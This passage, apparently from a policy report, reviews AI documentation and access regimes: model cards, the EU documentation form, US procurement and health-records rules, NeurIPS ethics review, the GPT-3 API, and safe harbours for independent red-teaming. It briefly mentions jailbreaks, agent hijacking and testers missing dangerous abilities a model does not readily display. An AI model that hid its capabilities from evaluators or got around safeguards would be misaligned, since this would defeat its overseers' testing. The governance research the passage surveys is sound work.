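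It is also unclear whether a good card brings a model more users. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They tracked downloads for three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a comparison group. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday had hidden an effect in the larger batch, which is possible, but an effect that appears only in the smaller batch is weak evidence that better cards increase downloads.

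Each of those cards took about 40 minutes to write, so the effort of writing does not explain why so many cards contain so little information. But 40 minutes is only enough time to collect what people already know about a model, not to test it on different groups.

Cards are also hard to compare, although Mitchell and colleagues intended them partly for that purpose. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for usage information alone. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, while about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Mamirov and colleagues blame incentives, because documentation takes staff time and can help competitors, and outsiders have no practical way to check whether it is complete.

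Puhlfürß and colleagues closely read ten model cards, five of them from a group that earlier studies had praised. All ten described the quality of the data, training or testing, but explanations of what affects accuracy seemed scarce. They suspect the original model card design is partly responsible for thin ethical content, because it left "ethical considerations" vague and put them near the end.

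### The European Union's form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation and to inform the firms that build products on their models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added a Model Documentation Form, which the final version kept that July. Oliver and Bommasani present the form as a convenience in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that signs the Code must record the information but may use another format.

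The form has a good deal in common with the 2019 card, but different people may read it.

| Information | 2019 card | EU form | Who may read the EU entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name and release date | Yes | Yes | Regulators and downstream firms |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes, or else forbidden uses | Regulators and downstream firms |
| Types of source for the training data | In outline | Yes | Regulators and downstream firms |
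| How the developer obtained and chose the data | In outline | Yes | Regulators |
| Steps to detect bias in the training data | No separate field | Yes | Regulators |
| Number of parameters | No separate field | Yes | Exact figure for the EU's AI Office; a range for national regulators and downstream firms |
| Computing power used in training | No | Yes | Regulators, with more precision for the AI Office |
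| Energy used in training | No | Yes | Regulators |
| Test results, overall or by group | Yes | No | Not applicable |

Developers must give downstream firms, the companies that build the model into their own products, those firms' part of the form without waiting for a request. They must also normally answer further necessary questions within 14 days. Regulators have to request the information, state their legal basis and ask only for what they strictly need. Everyone who receives the information must keep trade secrets confidential. The public has no right to see the form, though the Code encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of it. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, had hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek redress.

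The biggest change from the 2019 card, which mainly reported performance, is that the EU form leaves out test results. It mainly describes how a developer built a model and what went into it. The field closest to the card's original concern covers bias in the training data, and downstream firms do not see it. A firm that wants to know whether a model makes more mistakes with some customers than with others would have to ask the developer or run its own tests.

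The form omits error rates partly because a general-purpose model has no single task on which to measure them, and its accuracy for a particular group depends on the product around it. The Code also has a separate chapter with further documentation duties for the most powerful models. Even so, a firm that relied on the form alone would learn a model's maximum input size but not how often the model is wrong.

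The legal duty covers most developers, whether or not they sign the Code. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models that meet certain conditions, unless the model poses what it calls systemic risk. Companies that sign must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

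### A condition of selling to the US government

In the United States, model cards entered government practice through purchasing. On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money, issued memorandum M-26-04 to carry out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under that order, the language models that agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral.

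OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies seeking to buy a language model to request four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy (the developer's list of forbidden uses), "Model, System, and/or Data Cards", guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles. OMB notes that cards often summarise the training process, the risks and the model's test scores, and that few vendors produce all three types. OMB does not list the fields a card must have.

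An agency may ask for more, including the results of tests for political bias and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. But OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. Agencies should also write the requirements into their contracts, with the right to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

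Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. Agencies also need not apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, although they should still check them before use. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

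The memorandum gives model cards a new purpose. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned with models that make more mistakes about some people than others, while OMB wants to know whether a model favours a political ideology. A card can serve both purposes because its contents are so loosely defined. For the same reason, a vendor can probably satisfy the request with a card that contains little detail, unless the agency decides it needs more to judge the model.

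### The health-records rule and its repeal

The most detailed US requirement applied to hospital software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health records systems, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Its 2023 rule, HTI-1, added a requirement for certified software that offers predictive tools, such as an alert for possible sepsis.

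From January 2025, developers of such software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how its developers validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that ONC itself called the attributes the "AI model card" requirements.

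This was closer to the 2019 card than the EU form is, because it covered how well a model performed as well as how it was built. It was also an easier case, because a sepsis alert does one job for a known set of patients, so a developer can measure how often it is right.

In December 2025, less than a year after the model card requirements took effect, ONC proposed to "fully remove" them (ONC fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) noted that the requirements were among the few federal transparency rules for AI in healthcare.

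ONC announced the final repeal on 26 October 2026 as part of a rule called HTI-5. The agency had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped the model cards (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). The projected saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it does not show what the cards cost. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

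ONC's argument about usefulness has some merit, because a hospital gains little from 31 facts that no doctor reads. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC made that argument, which is not long to show an effect on patients. The information may also help the people who choose a hospital's software, even if doctors never read it.

### Whether the card became a formality

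Critics have good evidence that a developer can follow the model card norm in form while disclosing very little. Nearly every popular open-weight model has a card, but many cards have no limitations section, no test results by group and no safety information beyond a general warning. A thin card may be worse than none if buyers assume from it that somebody has checked the model.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits. Liang and colleagues note that model cards, unlike scientific papers, do not go through peer review.

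Officials can more easily require a document that companies already produce. OMB could ask for model cards in a single line because vendors knew what they were and the larger ones had them ready. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) based a proposal for reporting under EU law on the model card's sections before the AI Act was final. The long system cards that leading developers now publish with their products, covering safety tests and safeguards, also grew out of the practice of publishing model cards.

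Documentation requirements might have been possible without the model card. Lawmakers wrote the AI Act's documentation duties into its annexes, and the EU could have designed a form for them from scratch, as regulators have done for medicines and cars. The card probably made requirements cheaper and quicker to introduce, and less controversial with companies.

Officials gained more from model cards when they specified the contents. ONC listed 31 items, which entitled hospitals to performance data that vendors might otherwise have withheld. OMB adopted the name without a list, so vendors still decide most of what goes into the card. ONC's stricter rule lasted less than two years, and OMB's is still in force. Neither the EU form nor OMB's minimum request includes separate results for different groups of people, the part that Mitchell and colleagues considered most important and that developers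 were already leaving out.

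## Impact statements at AI conferences

Hugging Face lets developers leave the harder parts of a model card empty. A conference can be stricter, because it decides which papers to publish and researchers' careers depend on those decisions. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a separate statement about the work's effects on society. It dropped that requirement a year later.

The idea of impact statements came from a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, who belonged to a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. As Shevlane recounts, they thought computing researchers used their papers to promote the benefits of their work and ignored its harms, such as those to privacy, employment and democracy. Peer review was a practical place to intervene because every paper already went through it.

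People on Twitter had attacked some of the papers NeurIPS published in 2019, including one on generating a picture of a speaker's face from a recording of their voice. One of the 2020 organisers, whom Shevlane calls Taylor, told him that the previous year's committee had said the new organisers really had to deal with the matter.

### The rules in 2020

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to discuss the "potential broader impact of their work", including its ethical aspects and its good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. If their work was very theoretical or general, authors could write that a statement did not apply, and NeurIPS (2020) suggested a sentence for this in its advice to authors. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but the conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of it.

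Ethics review was a separate process, and it could stop a paper. The call allowed the organisers to reject a submission on ethical grounds however good the science was, for example if its main purpose was to cause injury. Ordinary reviewers flagged papers that worried them, and specialists in ethics then assessed those the organisers otherwise expected to accept. Thirteen papers went through this process in 2020, and the organisers rejected four. (A later study describes rejection on ethical grounds as new in 2021, but the 2020 call already provided for it.)

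Taylor told Shevlane that the organisers had deliberately given authors little guidance. They expected the first year's statements to serve as precedents.

### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the 2020 conference. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Authors effectively opted out in 185 papers (10%), some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 2% for applications papers and only 25% for theory papers, even though the organisers had told theorists they did not need to write a statement.

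The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions.

Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent under two hours on their impact statements, and just under half had spent under one. One respondent, whom Shevlane quotes, wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the subject.

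The statements also emphasized benefits more than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative". This measure is crude because an author can describe a benefit to hospitals or a threat to privacy without using any such word. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos noticed the same tendency when they read a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Some authors left out harms, mentioned them only briefly or denied that there were any. The most common themes were bias (24% of the sample), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%).

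An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal blamed peer review. In his view, authors want their papers accepted, so they avoid opinions that might annoy a reviewer and write about safe subjects, such as climate change and unemployment. The sample fits his explanation only loosely, because just 10% of the statements dealt with the environment and 6% with labour, though bias and privacy may have been equally safe choices. Several people also told Shevlane that company lawyers and publicity staff would vet anything the company's researchers wrote, since a journalist could easily turn a frank admission into a headline.

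### The checklist

New organisers took over for 2021. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) reported that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The organisers therefore replaced the compulsory section with a compulsory checklist on reproducibility, research ethics, limitations and social impact. Authors had to state whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. They could answer "no", and the organisers told reviewers to reward candour.

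The discussion of social impact now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine. They encouraged authors to use the extra page for this discussion, but authors could use it for other material, such as another experiment.

Most authors stopped writing about impact in 2021. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion of impact in 768 (32.9%). The year before, 90% of papers had contained more than an opt-out. The search may have missed some discussions. Liu and colleagues found none in a dozen of the remaining 1,566 papers, but a sample that small cannot rule out a miss rate of one in five. Even at that rate, fewer than half of the 2021 papers would have discussed impact.

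NeurIPS required impact statements before researchers were in the habit of writing them, and one year of the requirement did not create the habit. Because the page limit changed, it is hard to say how much of the decline came from indifference and how much from lack of space.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 discussions. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2.2% described one that the authors had already put into practice. Some authors left reducing harm to whoever applied the method. Others wrote that their paper added no risks beyond those of its subfield, an argument that anyone publishing in the subfield could make.

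The rules have changed little since then. In this year's handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist and asks authors to consider negative effects, which they can discuss anywhere within the nine pages. It does not require a section on broader impacts. Under the checklist guidelines, NeurIPS rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing. The conference thus enforces the checklist more strictly than it ever enforced the impact statement, though it accepts "no" as an answer to most of the questions.

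### Why ethics review turned to wording

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers extended ethics review to every flagged paper and recruited 105 ethics reviewers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reported that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

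Chance played a part in which papers were flagged. As part of a wider experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The ethics reviewers also disagreed on about a quarter of the papers that two of them read, with one seeing an ethical issue and the other seeing none.

Shevlane compares the process with an episode in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard and others feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. They arranged for a journal to register new papers on nuclear fission, so that the authors would get credit, but delay printing them. The plan failed when a French team published the key result elsewhere. NeurIPS had the formal power to hold back dangerous work, but it did not try to. It gave a Best Paper award to the GPT-3 paper, although OpenAI had worried about the model's misuse.

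Shevlane describes NeurIPS's rules as a knowledge-control regime that governed how researchers wrote and thought but had little effect on the spread of risky technology. He attributes this to how conferences work.

Conferences review papers one at a time, but the risks of AI accumulate across many papers. Backpropagation, which adjusts a neural network's weights during training, appeared in a paper in 1986. It became important only after researchers combined it with other techniques and much faster computers, so a reviewer in 1986 could hardly have predicted its effects. Most NeurIPS papers likewise contribute general methods, and fewer than 20% of papers at the 2019 conference were filed under applications.

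In a submission to ICLR, another large conference, the authors wrote that their work was relevant to machines with general intelligence, which might one day escape human control. A reviewer asked them to be more specific about the implications of their own paper. They deleted the passage and wrote that they could foresee no negative social impact.

Rejection was also too harsh to use often. A safety researcher told Shevlane that the most dangerous papers are, roughly, the ones that advance AI the most. A conference that acted on this view would have to reject much of its best work, and its members would not tolerate that.

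Researchers do not control, and usually do not know, what other people build with their methods. Ethics reviewers therefore asked authors to fix what they could, such as the wording of the paper, the consent of participants, the pay of data labelers, and the choice of dataset. One paper introduced recordings of brain activity for training software to estimate how hard someone is thinking. Its ethics review concentrated on data protection, although the participants had consented and the data were anonymous, and did not cover what employers, for example, might do with such software.

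Another paper presented an AI method for reconstructing a full MRI scan from a faster, less complete one. An ethics reviewer worried that hospitals might adopt the method before anyone had validated it. The organisers accepted the paper and asked the authors to add a warning against medical use without further study by medical professionals. The request was sensible and required only a sentence or two. But a company that builds scanners has no duty to obey the warning, and its engineers may never read it.

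Shevlane took notes on the reviews of only 14 papers, so his examples may not be typical. Liu and colleagues studied all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, and their results support him on remedies more than on subject matter. About 70% of the reviews raised issues beyond paperwork and compliance, including discrimination, surveillance and misuse, but reviewers mostly recommended adding text. They asked authors to add material in 67% of the reviews and to remove some in 6%. These figures cover all the accepted papers that had an ethics review but leave out 215 rejected papers whose reviews are not public.

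### The organisers' case

Bengio and colleagues described ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive", and the organisers did not consider it a failure for blocking so little. They sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers even when the science was too weak for acceptance, because authors could use the advice in later work.

Ethics reviewers recommended some changes that went beyond wording, including extra experiments, different datasets and limits on who could get the code. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons, and found papers using them that ordinary reviewers had not flagged. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, and Liu and colleagues found that those who replied were generally willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions.

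That is fair evidence that ethics review improved some papers. None of these studies measured whether it taught researchers to choose different projects. The drop in impact discussions in 2021 is a discouraging sign, since authors who had learned to value these discussions could have kept including them without a rule.

Impact statements may have come too late in a project to teach researchers much anyway. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) points out that conferences enforce their rules only at the end of a project, after researchers have settled on their data and methods. It proposes a review board that would begin discussing a project's impact with researchers near the start.

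### NAACL and the Code of Ethics

NAACL, a conference on language processing, introduced an ethics review in 2021, with similar results. Reviewers and organisers flagged about 150 papers. According to *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021), seven received conditional acceptances, and the conference eventually published six of them. Most of the conditions concerned research on human subjects. For instance, authors had to clarify what oversight their studies had gone through (NAACL, *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, 2021). The following year the conference adopted a checklist largely based on the one from NeurIPS, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. The NeurIPS checklist asked less of authors than the 2020 statement had.

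In 2023 NeurIPS published a Code of Ethics. Reviewers flagged 502 papers that year, or 3.77% of submissions, according to NeurIPS (2023). The current code is most specific about matters within an author's control. For example, researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and should not use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them. The code also bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics reviewers still only advise. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) reserves rejection for rare and gross violations, and notes that in past cases the organisers invited authors to revise and resubmit.

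The code also covers the release of models. Researchers should document a model with a structured template, and the reading list includes the original model card paper. If a model carries a high risk of misuse, they should release it with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. But these rules apply only to people who submit papers, so a company that sells a model without submitting a paper doesn't go through the conference's ethics review.

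## GPT-3 and access through an interface

NeurIPS could review OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, but OpenAI alone decided who could use the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not release the weights. Instead, on 11 June 2020, it launched an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get back the model's continuation.

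The API let OpenAI admit customers one at a time, monitor how they used it, change the rules and close accounts, none of which it could do with a published version of GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) cited this control as one of its reasons for not releasing the weights, since it could not predict how people would use its models.

### From waiting list to launch

In early 2021, developers who wanted to build applications with GPT-3 first had to fill in a form about their background and their reasons for wanting access, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. The waiting list held tens of thousands of people, and OpenAI admitted them in batches. Once admitted, developers could experiment with the models on a web page called the Playground and start building.

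A developer who built an application on GPT-3 needed OpenAI's permission to launch it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally considered safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. OpenAI was especially wary of open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of whatever text they like. A chatbot that only did mathematics would probably be approved. Because GPT-3 tended to continue the pattern in its input, the developer could narrow the chatbot to mathematics by placing each user's question after a few sample questions and answers, including one where the chatbot declines to answer a question about politics.

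She then requested a pre-launch review. OpenAI's form asked who would use the application, how much text they could enter and what she would do to limit misuse. It also asked for a short video of each feature, showing what happened when somebody typed something irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or more questions. Someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff told a developer in a forum thread, *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, that a high-level summary of the system should be enough. The review therefore relied heavily on what developers chose to tell OpenAI.

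OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, citing its progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021), but kept the review for about another year. According to the list of changes in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), developers could launch without waiting for approval from 25 October 2022, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. The company said better automated monitoring had made this possible. Three weeks after dropping registration, it launched ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of the kind it had discouraged its customers from building.

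Other companies had adopted similar rules. AI21 Labs, for example, told customers whose applications had more than 100 users a month to give those users a way to report harmful text. In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models*, which listed approval before launch as one way to enforce a provider's rules. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the document. OpenAI dropped its own approval step five months later, but in 2026 developers returned to vetting users for some of their most capable models.

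### What OpenAI learned from watching

In 2019 OpenAI's staff searched public forums for signs of GPT-2 misuse. With the GPT-3 API, they could look directly at users' requests. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

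OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier propagandists had written long articles, but a pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations. A company that hosts its model can test a safeguard like this and replace it. Hosting also let OpenAI, working with Microsoft, cut off state-backed hackers who were using its later models. OpenAI (2024) pointed out that the hackers could have run the models on their own machines if they had had the weights.

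Outsiders could not check any of this. OpenAI did not say how many users it had examined or how many cases it might have missed, so readers could not work out a rate from "hundreds". In 2022 the company was still exploring ways to publish incident statistics.

### Structured access

Shevlane's chapter generalized OpenAI's arrangement into a theory of structured access, which means letting people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. A file of weights is both a tool and information that people can copy and inspect. Publishing the file gives away both, while an API gives people only the use of the tool.

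Withholding part of a release is a poor substitute for providing access through an interface. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model could not reply without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had the whole chatbot.

Shevlane divides the developer's controls into two kinds. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what, either through its training or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits, for instance by retraining the model. These controls include keeping the weights secret and capping requests so that a customer cannot cheaply train an imitation on the model's answers. GPT-2 does not count as structured access, because people who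 downloaded a version could alter it.

Controlling a model's use through an interface works only if the model is expensive to copy, which GPT-2 was not. Even an expensive model may not stay out of reach for long. Meta released OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, in 2022, nearly two years after OpenAI launched its API. OpenAI's rules were then less of an obstacle to anyone with access to Meta's model and the hardware to run it. Training a substitute on a model's outputs also remains a concern, and OpenAI's current policy forbids its customers to do this.

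Outsiders must also find the interface good enough for their work, or they will build their own model, as the GROVER team did in 2019. For many businesses, GPT-3's API was more convenient than a download, because running such a large model took money and expertise. Researchers had more to lose from not having the model itself. Shevlane suggested that developers could let them fine-tune a model remotely, or could run their analysis software on it and send back the results.

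Structured access also requires users and the public to trust the company hosting the model. Shevlane acknowledged that it concentrates power in companies that may have a commercial interest in their own decisions. He proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules, or that a shared repository host many developers' models and control who can access each one.

He also doubted that publishing weights spreads power, because downloading a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others use it. He added that some tools mainly help people who already have authority. If handcuffs became widely available, for example, the police would still hold the power to make arrests. This is a fair objection to the claim that open release is democratic in itself. It does little to defend the 2020 API, though, because OpenAI wrote the rules, enforced them and could change them without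 consulting anyone.

### The gradient of release

An API is one of several options between secrecy and publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them in six levels. Irene Solaiman, by then at Hugging Face, had been the lead author of OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only a paper or announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
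| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | A page or chat window for entering requests | Midjourney's image generator |
| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM, by the BigScience project |

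Release options lower in the table let outsiders study the system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over its use. Staged release doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it describes a path over time, which can end at any of the lower levels. Developers can also restrict hosted, API or downloadable models to approved users. This is unreliable for downloads because approved users can pass on the file, as happened in 2023 with LLaMA, which Meta offered to researchers by application.

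Solaiman plotted prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 by how their developers first released them. After GPT-2, developers more often closed or limited access to language models. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind most often kept systems fully closed, and OpenAI most often offered restricted access.

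The list was not exhaustive, and it cannot show that GPT-2's release caused the change. Large companies also built many of the largest models, so size, risk and commercial value rose together. BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers developed in the open, shows that size alone did not force developers to keep a model closed. In 2025, OpenAI moved partway back toward open release when it announced plans for an open model, which Fortune (2025) described as its first since GPT-2.

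### Safety and revenue

OpenAI was open about its commercial motive for choosing an API. It gave three reasons and listed paying for its research first, ahead of making large models accessible to smaller firms and responding to misuse. In September 2020 it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

Evidence also supports the safety motive. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 before it had any product to sell. With GPT-3, it ran a waiting list for developers for 17 months, turned down some applications and banned uses that people would presumably have paid for, such as adult content.

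Most of this evidence fits either a safety motive or a commercial one. A waiting list also helps a company that is short of computers, and a ban on offensive content protects its reputation. OpenAI noted in 2022 that limits meant to curb spam also helped customers control their spending. It added that customers preferred models it had trained to follow instructions, a project it had begun as safety research. OpenAI may have ended the pre-launch review because it trusted its monitoring, because it wanted more customers, or for both reasons.

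GPT-3 was both worrying and valuable, so safety and profit both favoured restricting access to it. Separating the two motives would require a case in which they favoured different decisions, such as a harmless model that earned a lot of money. OpenAI published the weights of CLIP and of Whisper, which transcribes speech, but these were probably less dangerous and less lucrative than GPT-3. A record of the paying customers OpenAI refused would help, but its posts about the API don't include such figures.

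### The Stanford proposal for a review board

By 2022 each developer had its own release policy. Meta and BigScience favoured open release, OpenAI offered an API, Microsoft offered an API to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers should not set these policies alone, because one careless release could harm everybody and because they could learn from one another's mistakes.

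Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a review board for "foundation models", large models that people can adapt to many tasks. A developer would announce which models were available for study. A researcher would then submit two or three pages on the project's purpose, the access it needed and how to manage its risks. A study of bias might need only an API, while work on a new fine-tuning method might need the weights. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review the proposal and recommend approval, rejection or delay. The group expected norms to emerge from many such decisions, much as courts build up case law.

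Under the proposal, the developer would make the final decision. The only penalty for overruling the board would be that the wider community would know. Joining would therefore have reduced developers' formal power very little, and they could have stayed out without losing much.

There is no public sign that the board ever met. Sixteen days after the proposal, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint recommendations that did not include such a board. Percy Liang, the proposal's first author, praised them as a first step but added that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result.

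### What an API hides from researchers

In 2020, OpenAI offered academics access to GPT-3, but it started with "a very limited number" of them and reported tens of thousands of applicants. It gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so OpenAI also influenced which questions researchers could ask about its own model.

Researchers who were given access saw only part of the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access opens all of the model's internal workings to the tester, who can also fine-tune it. Testers with only black-box access are more likely to miss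 a dangerous ability that the model has but does not readily display.

An API also makes results hard to interpret and repeat. If a request fails, the model may have refused it, or a separate filter may have blocked it. The company may also change or retire the model before anyone can repeat the experiment. Researchers may even have to infer basic facts about a model, as the research collective EleutherAI did when it used test scores to infer the sizes of the models behind OpenAI's API.

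Companies have some good reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that a malicious tester could misuse a version without safeguards. They think remote tools, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms could manage most of these risks.

### Safe harbours for independent testing

Researchers also feared losing their accounts. Testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime requires asking it to, which the company's terms usually forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image company, repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its model reproduced copyrighted pictures. None of the seven developers in the study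 offered comprehensive protection for such research. The evidence on how much fear deterred research is weaker, because it came from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such work.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and avoid harming users or their privacy.

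Criminals could pose as researchers. The legal promise largely avoids this problem, because a court can examine afterwards whether somebody followed the rules. Account suspensions are harder to handle, because a company has to react while the suspicious requests are arriving. The proposal therefore suggested that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that companies run a transparent appeals process. Liang and Bommasani co-wrote the proposal, which revived their idea of letting outsiders help decide who gets access.

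Companies have adopted parts of this. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that join promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own programmes, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. In March 2026 OpenAI began paying for reports of safety problems, such as ways to hijack an AI agent, but excluded most "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards (OpenAI, 2026).

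### Evaluators inside the companies

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that access still depended on the developer's discretion and rarely began more than a few weeks before a launch. Two organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had less than a week.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* supported the idea because a model's risks depend partly on how its developer uses and supervises it internally, and nobody can test that through an API.

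The main dispute since then has been over publication. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), demanding that evaluators keep full editorial control. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI's principles give companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

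On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice but argued that the programme fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

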